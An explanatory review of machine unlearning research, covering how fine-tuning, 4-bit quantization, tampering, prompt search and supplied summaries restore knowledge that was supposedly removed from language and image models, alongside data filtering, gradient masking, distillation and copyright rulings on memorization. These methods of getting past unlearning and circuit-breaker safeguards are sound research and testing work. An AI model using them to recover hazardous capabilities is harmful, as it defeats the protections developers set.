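A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose may restore forgotten material even if the customer's data contains none of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* using retraining text that left out the answers. Not all earlier tests did this. Lynch and colleagues, for example, had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions.

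Hu and colleagues used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. They then retrained it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, the model named her again in over 70% of cases. Stronger unlearning made the name harder to recover. In another experiment, a model memorized an excerpt from one of the novels and then unlearned it. After training on general facts about the main characters, it reproduced some of the excerpt word for word.

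A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and made it unlearn the lists until it never wrote the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model went back to writing the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, and in no test if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them.

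#### Repair and relearning

The same study retrained models on general public articles after they had unlearned hazardous biology. In one case, the average grade for a model's answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with biology, because the unlearned model's answers were partly gibberish and relearning to write sentences would raise its grades on any subject.

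*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining Zephyr 7B after gradient ascent raised accuracy on the forgotten subject by about 17 percentage points. General accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, because the retraining had partly repaired a broken model. Repair is less likely to explain the study's broader pattern, in which retraining restored the most accuracy on forgotten material for the methods that had looked best beforehand.

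#### Topic or sentence form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the topic of the retraining text matters less for restoring unlearned knowledge than earlier work had suggested. In the earlier work, the sets of closely related text were sometimes larger, so the models got more training on them. When Yoon and colleagues trained models equally on every set, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about him.

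They then tried to recover the full names of TOFU's invented authors by retraining on one of two groups of questions. The first group asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. Retraining on the second group consistently recovered more of the forgotten names, even though questions in the first group could contain those names. At one stage of gradient ascent, the first group recovered nothing, while the second worked almost immediately.

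The unlearning had apparently taught the model to avoid a type of sentence ("The author's full name is ...") more than it had erased the names. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. That might remove more of the information, or it might suppress the information in more types of sentence without removing it.

For variants of RMU, however, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that irrelevant text did not restore the knowledge, while a small amount of relevant text restored it fully. Text from one of WMDP's subjects, biology or cybersecurity, also restored knowledge of the other.

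#### What to compare with

Some relearning tests fine-tune the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its new unlearning method and a rival method do worse under this kind of test. This is weak evidence that the facts were hidden rather than removed, because a model that had never seen them would also learn them from this training. Unusually fast learning would be stronger evidence, but testers would need to know how fast a model learns the facts when it has never seen them.

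*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a model retrained without the facts. Recovery counts as evidence that the facts remained only if it exceeds the retrained model's. The study used knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and take much less computation to retrain.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Companies and hobbyists do this routinely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they kept 83%.

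The simplest form of rounding is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $w$ is a weight, $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the gap between the values that the rounded weight can take. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both round to 25, and the change is gone. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. Zhang and colleagues accordingly found that 8-bit rounding made little difference.

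Because unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damage, coarse rounding can leave the unlearned model almost the same as the original one.

The objection that a test might teach the text afresh doesn't apply here, because a rounding rule contains no text from any novel. Zhang and colleagues also had a retrained model for comparison. The table shows how closely three models reproduced the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unlearned model was made with a version of gradient ascent that keeps predictions on retained text close to those of the original model.

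| Model | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Before rounding, the unlearned model looked just like the retrained one. Rounding brought back most of the text in the unlearned model but did not change the retrained model, which is some of the clearest evidence in the field that unlearning can hide text without removing it.

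Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the weights may simply have moved too far for the rounding to undo the change. A model unlearned by gradient ascent, with nothing to protect its other abilities, passed but could no longer answer questions about the material it was supposed to retain. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes to selected parts of the model, which kept much of the text from returning, but one version's score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero.

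### Tampering as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tests that change the model with tests that only search for better prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, producing 65 models of varying strength, and ran 11 tests on each. Five tests used prompts, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

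The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the methods, along with a score for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Model | Before any test | Best prompt test | Best tampering test | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
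| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting got the best overall score for unlearning, and someone who tested the model only with prompts would have had little reason to doubt it. After a very small amount of further training, the model performed nearly as well on the unlearned material as the original had. For every method that kept the model useful, testers could recover more than 30 percentage points on that material.

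Some of the tests further trained the models on biology papers, which may have taught them a little. Che and colleagues couldn't measure how much because they had no model without the hazardous knowledge to compare. But the amount of text was small, and the best tampering test raised the original model's score by only one point, so new learning is unlikely to explain jumps of 40 points in the unlearned models.

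Tampering also helped estimate what prompts might one day reveal. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best prompt test. On 60 of the models, fine-tuning did at least about as well as a prompt attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers had no access to. A developer who keeps the weights secret therefore still has a reason to run these tests, since they give a cautious estimate of what users could find. The estimate is not a guaranteed maximum, because fine-tuning did worse than the institute's attack on five models, and all the models came from one version of Llama.

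#### Resistance is not absence

TAR withstood tampering, as it was designed to, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues found its robustness unremarkable. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared toolkit for tampering tests, measures general ability as well as safety, which makes such cases easier to spot.

A model that remains useful and resists retraining might still contain the knowledge, because developers can make fine-tuning slow or difficult without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material. When they searched more widely for training settings that worked, the RepNoise model became as accurate as the original model did after fine-tuning. A tester who stopped searching earlier would have wrongly concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge.

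### Measurements inside the model

Large models are too complicated for anyone to read a fact off the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore used two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. The networks learned to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each clause stood for a concept, and its pattern could be seen directly in the weights.

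They erased a clause in three ways: gradient ascent, the task vector method and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to know the clause better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. After erasing the clause, they fine-tuned each network on clauses unrelated to the erased one.

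Recognition of the erased clause returned in 46% of the networks unlearned by gradient ascent, 83% of those unlearned by the task vector method, and none of those unlearned by distillation. The first two methods left the clause's pattern almost intact in the weights, while the distilled network had a different pattern from the start. It relearned the clause from examples of that clause alone, but not from the full original dataset, which also contained the clause. Slow relearning can therefore have causes other than the absence of the capability, such as how the network has organized the rest of what it has learned.

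To find out how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues measured

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

Here $d_f$ is the change in a clause's weights during the later fine-tuning, and $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of that change along the line between the erased and the original weights. The fraction was close to 1. Since recognition also returned, the fine-tuning probably moved the weights back toward their original values rather than just disturbing them. This conclusion needs some caution, because the fraction was nearly as high for clauses that nobody had erased. All the inputs in a clause play the same role, so their weights may tend to move together regardless of the training.

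#### An audit in bits

Goel and colleagues apply their probes, which test whether a text belonged to the forget set, to both the original language model and the unlearned one. Information that both models carry about this is residual knowledge, and information that only the original carries is unlearned knowledge. The results for an 8-billion-weight Llama on TOFU, in bits, were:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual |
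|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained from scratch | not given | 0.002 |

The retrained model's score is reassuring because the probes found practically no residual knowledge in a model that had none. Residual knowledge also predicted how well fine-tuning would reverse the unlearning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 for three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

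The exact values are less reliable. Under Goel and colleagues' equations, the two columns should add up to the information in the original model, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method. But the sums range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU.

#### What probes miss

RMU has the least residual knowledge in this audit, but Deeb and Roger's test recovered nearly everything after RMU, including the fine-tuned birthdays. One reason may be that the audit tests for traces of membership, not for the facts. Another may be that probes measure only the activity that a text triggers, and a linear probe only adds up that activity with fixed weights. After RMU, a probe placed beyond the scrambled layer may find only noise, even though the model's weights that would normally produce the answer are still there.

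*Beyond Forgetting* found the same using the logit lens, which translates activity from the middle of a model into the words it would lead to. In some models the lens showed no trace of the forgotten knowledge, but changing the weights restored accuracy to nearly its original level.

*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) tests unlearning by reconstructing training examples from a model's weights before and after the process and comparing the results. Many older checks instead need the data's owner to plant marked examples before training, and later fine-tuning can wipe out the marks. Using reconstruction, Xu and colleagues found that some unlearning by fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the influence of the examples it was meant to remove.

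### Erasing a concept from an image model

Developers of image generators use a similar technique called concept erasure, which changes the weights so that a prompt for a church or a Van Gogh, for example, no longer produces one. Many methods start from the concept's name. Some change only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the picture. Such a change can act like a blocklist inside the weights, breaking the link between the word "church" and pictures of churches while the rest of the model can still draw them.

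In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call this avoidance and contrast it with destruction, which makes the model itself unlikely to draw the concept. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, first when the prompt named it and then after a search for an input that would bring it back. The last column gives the accuracy for concepts the method should have left alone.

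| Method | Concept named | After searching for an input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits cross-attention) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (fine-tunes cross-attention) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

With the plain name, all five look successful. The search separates them sharply, and the two methods that work on cross-attention do worst.

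The search used textual inversion, which adjusts an artificial "word" until it leads the model to generate an image of a given concept. Such a word might add new information to the model, and Lu and colleagues had no comparison model that had never seen a church. However, the search mostly failed on models treated with the last three methods. If the word alone had supplied the picture, the search should have worked better on those models, unless they were too damaged to use the word.

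In another test, the researchers added some extra noise back after each step of image generation and kept the best of several attempts. The noise let the image move further from its usual path but added no information about the concept. ESD-x produced the erased concept 30.7% of the time and UCE 21.9%, compared with 2.7% for gradient ascent. In a few cases, this brought back a concept, such as a church, that the searches had failed to recover.

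Results are harder to interpret when the tester gives the model part of a picture, because the surrounding paint or a half-finished church shows the model some of what to draw. The search had failed against the task vector method, but a model altered with that method could still fill in a missing piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. When the original model drew the first ten of 50 steps and STEREO's model finished the picture, the erased concept appeared 21.2% of the time.

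The methods that best resisted these tests also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and that damage may explain some of their resistance. It isn't always obvious which concepts are unrelated. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, and current methods don't give developers enough control to choose.

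## Models trained without the material

Most relearning tests lack a model that never learned the material. Since 2025 several research groups have trained such models, usually fairly small, by leaving a subject out of the data or confining it to weights they could delete. They then tried to bring the subject back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, contrasts this approach with safety fine-tuning, which often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain.

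A model trained this way is the closest thing to one known to lack the capability, but only if the developer actually left the material out. The largest of these academic studies started from about 410 million documents, which is too many for people to read, so a program has to choose which ones to leave out.

### Sorting the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model without the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. The first stage of their filter is a blocklist. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous topics and confirm that each term was relevant. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of biology in general. A document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a classifier that reads the text and estimates how likely it is to be hazardous.

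A keyword list flags harmless text here, as it does in a chatbot. This one includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so it could match a news report about a vaccination campaign. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In one part of the training data, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half, even though the researchers had set it to reject anything with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

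Still, keywords work better for filtering training data than for guarding a chatbot. A user who gets a refusal can reword the request, but virologists writing papers years ago had no reason to avoid a list that didn't exist yet. The filter is more likely to miss material outside scientific papers. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles before training and testing the filter.

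### What the filtered models lacked

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more worked questions. They trained one model on all of the data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" model used the same first-stage data, but in the second stage the classifier made the final decision and removed 4.96%.

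The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any biology. They dropped questions that three other language models could guess from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the choices together. The researchers instead measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

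| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | not applicable |

The filtered models performed at about chance level when the answers were scored separately. On multiple choice they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, perhaps because the choices still contained clues or because general knowledge of biology was enough to rule some of them out. A side experiment makes the first explanation more plausible. The researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous papers, expecting lower scores, but the scores often rose. False text shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect the models had become better at exploiting the test's format.

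Even the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance on the second version, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. To save money, O'Brien and colleagues had trained it only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP questions. A filter that works on such a weak model may not work on one that would otherwise learn far more.

The results of further training are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected after training. The main competing method was circuit breaking, called representation rerouting in the earlier tampering tests. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained the hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.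 This is good evidence that the filtered models had little to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They have published the models, giving other researchers a rare reference for testing unlearning.

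### Filtering individual words

Dropping whole documents from the training data also removes harmless text, and short passages on the unwanted subject remain in other documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French even though its developers had selected English pages, because a few of those pages quoted French sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this example and filters individual tokens instead.

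Their classifier labels each token as medical or not. It uses the text on both sides, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. During training, the software ignores the model's errors on medical tokens:

$$L = \sum_t m_t\,\big[-\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is token number $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still receives the medical tokens as input, but it is not trained to predict them. A stricter version, called token removal, also replaces them with a blank marker.

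The experiments used medicine in place of a dangerous subject because even the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was too small to have dangerous abilities. After token removal, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their results outside biology and medicine weren't noticeably worse.

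The figure of 7,000 needs some caution. The models' training budgets differed by only about two orders of magnitude, so the estimate seems to extrapolate well below the smallest model tested. The filter also acts directly on the error that the figure measures. The exam results avoid both problems, but they can't show how far behind the filtered models are once those models score no better than guessing.

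Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than document filtering had in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

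A developer may want a model to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about, so that it doesn't make up an answer. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easier to learn because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

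### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach keeps the unwanted material in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small group of weights, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, for the unwanted subject, and treat the training text in three ways:

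- Text labelled as belonging to the subject can change only the reserved weights. The software sets the update for all the others to zero.
- For some of the harmless text, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text, including any passages on the subject that the labels missed, trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$.

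This method tolerates labelling errors better than a filter does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens in ordinary training, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

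Gradient masking was also used to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring its biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. A model trained without the articles labelled as biology took 325 steps. One trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well took 350, but it was also worse at those subjects. Gradient masking was therefore about as hard to undo as the broader filter and left the model with more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

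These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Still, the design has an advantage over a topic classifier, because a developer could publish the model without the reserved weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. The public Claude Fable model, by contrast, still has the restricted capability in its weights.

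### Copying only what a model shows

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether an unlearned model is safe once it behaves exactly like one that never saw the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's predictions in both languages by minimising

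$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{copy}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $x$. $D$ is zero when the predictions are identical, and the training brought it close to zero.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it, although the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract.

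This is a serious problem for any test that checks only a model's answers. An ideal unlearning test would use the reference model as its standard, and the altered model met that standard while its weights still held a good deal of Korean.

Training a new network to imitate an unlearned model solves much of the problem, because knowledge that never affects the outputs doesn't reach the copy. This fits the results from the toy networks described earlier, where only distillation kept an erased clause from returning. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the training data for the unlearning step, and in some cases the copies resisted relearning almost as well as the reference model. But the copies inherit any capability that remains in the unlearned model's outputs. Distillation worked less well after RMU, which had left some multiplication and division in place.

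Training a network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its scale. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 resets it completely. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned one. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing power.

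### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the difference between facts and skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material from the training of a model hundreds of times larger than any of these. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot planned to publish them, so it couldn't rely on an outside filter. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company therefore removed cyberattack material from training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

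| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score had risen by 57.2 points since K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, whose cyber abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Neither model completed the hardest network.

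K3.1 Pro had also probably seen some of the material before. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter summary of Moonshot's announcement, that the model shares K3's base. Moonshot made its cuts later, in the mid-training data and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anything K3 had learned about hacking from its original web data could therefore remain in K3.1 Pro. Few developers have published such a comparison, and it is useful for showing what the later material added, but it doesn't show what a model trained with no such material could do.

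Even a complete removal might have left much of the skill. According to Maier, Moonshot found that hacking ability came from security content in its general data and security tasks among the practice problems, although no one had deliberately trained for it. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. But fixing a crash takes much the same work as finding a security flaw, since both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, writing a test and trying again. A data filter selects text by subject, so it would not remove a page about debugging.

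Facts are easier to leave out of a model than skills, because they often can't be worked out from anything else. A model that has seen ten thousand birthdays still can't work out another person's, so if a developer removes every page that gives that date, the model has to guess. Removing every page about hacking takes away examples and specialist terms, but the model can still combine the general abilities that hacking requires.

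O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require no particular knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack than those trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier detects text about medicine, which is only a stand-in for the text that makes a model better at medicine.

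The arithmetic experiment shows that a developer can leave some skills out of a model. Lee and colleagues trained their reference model only on addition and subtraction, and it did not learn multiplication. But the model was small and its training was narrow. Larger models are better at applying old abilities to new problems, so small-model experiments probably make skills look easier to remove than they would be in a model like Kimi.

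### Ways back to the missing knowledge

Even if the facts are gone from a model's weights, the model can still reason with them when a user puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous papers, then tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. In a 2024 paper on "ununlearning", Shumailov and colleagues argued that any method of removing knowledge can be bypassed this way. Shilov and colleagues cite that argument and expect the bypass to work against their own method too.

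Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering protected models better than filtering alone. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

Search tools can automatically supply the facts left out of a model's training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, because the user could have run the same search. Their argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is finding and combining dozens of papers. They also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

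Models can also learn about a subject from related ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without biology articles still learned some biology from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it predicted biology text better than the model trained without those subjects as well. A more capable model might infer more from the same articles. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might learn dangerous abilities from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt.

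Later training can teach the material from scratch. This doesn't show that the model already had it, but it limits how long the protection lasts once the weights are public. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could also use later training to add a subject back for approved users without repeating the whole run. They expect adding it back to remain expensive for an attacker.

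### The price of a filter's mistakes

The most compute-intensive version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter used 0.83% as much computing power as training one model. Training is the main expense. The project's contract for computing power came to $476,000, for models far smaller than commercial ones. A company that finds an omission in its training filter has to train again, retrain part of the way or resort to unlearning.

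A filter that removes too much text also keeps the model from learning harmless material. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.92% to 43.21%. The weak filter lowered it only to 44.82%, so the classifier seems to have been worth its small overhead. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may also have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

Researchers disagree about how much missed hazardous text will matter as models grow. Shilov and colleagues point to studies of data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. Those studies found that the number of documents needed to affect a model stays roughly constant as models get larger. If missed text works the same way, a filter that misses 2% of hazardous text becomes less adequate as datasets grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models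 grew, at least up to 1.8 billion weights.

Both findings could be right, because Rathi and Radford measured average performance across all of medicine, which takes a lot of text to learn, while a poisoning attack needs to teach only one specific behaviour. A filter could therefore prevent a model from learning most of a field and still let through a single dangerous fact. A developer can lower that risk by setting the filter to remove more of the doubtful text. In Rathi and Radford's tests, stricter settings further reduced the models' medical ability but also made them worse at everything else.

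Outsiders usually can't check where a company has set its filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful text before training, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result.

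## What courts have accepted as evidence

A company sued over copied output can add a filter, but a claim about the model itself requires evidence of what the weights contain. More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending in 2026, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, and most concern training. Only a few courts have ruled on the trained model, and the evidence before them differed greatly.

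### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific training data.

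The court inferred from the outputs that the lyrics were stored in the model. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and decided the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, another law firm's account, adds that the court accepted prompting as a way to test whether a work is in a model, and stressed that very simple prompts had been enough. As in the extraction studies, prompts that short can't have supplied the text.

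The court then held that memorization is itself a reproduction under German copyright law. The lyrics exist in the model only as probability values spread over many weights, but the court found this irrelevant as long as the model can produce them in recognisable form. ChatGPT had also invented some of the text, which didn't help OpenAI because the songs were still recognisable. A recognisable output with enough small errors to get past an exact-match filter would therefore still have counted as a reproduction.

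OpenAI had therefore infringed twice, once by storing the lyrics and once by showing them to users. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests output filters, licences or retraining. By the court's reasoning, a filter would stop the model from showing the lyrics, but the model would still store them. A case tracker's entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, so moving the model to servers abroad might satisfy that part of the order.

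The ruling is not final, as OpenAI had appealed by December 2025. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music site's report, described the appeal as still pending at the end of July 2026, and the tracker lists it at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question first. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case already before that court.

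In July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, a company that makes a music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports the presiding judge's reasoning that the songs went in during training and came out recognisably, so copyright could not simply vanish in between. Suno says the ruling misrepresents its technology, and it could still appeal. The inference is less secure here than it was for the lyrics, because a model can more easily produce a recognisable tune, or a recognisable Darth Vader, by generalizing than it can several verses of identical text.

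### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was an infringing copy of its photographs. This was a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy made elsewhere. Getty had dropped its main claim, about training, during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

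Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. It argued that it didn't need to, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK (Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). The judge disagreed and held that an infringing copy must be a copy. On the evidence, the weights held learned patterns and features and had never contained or stored a copy (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026).

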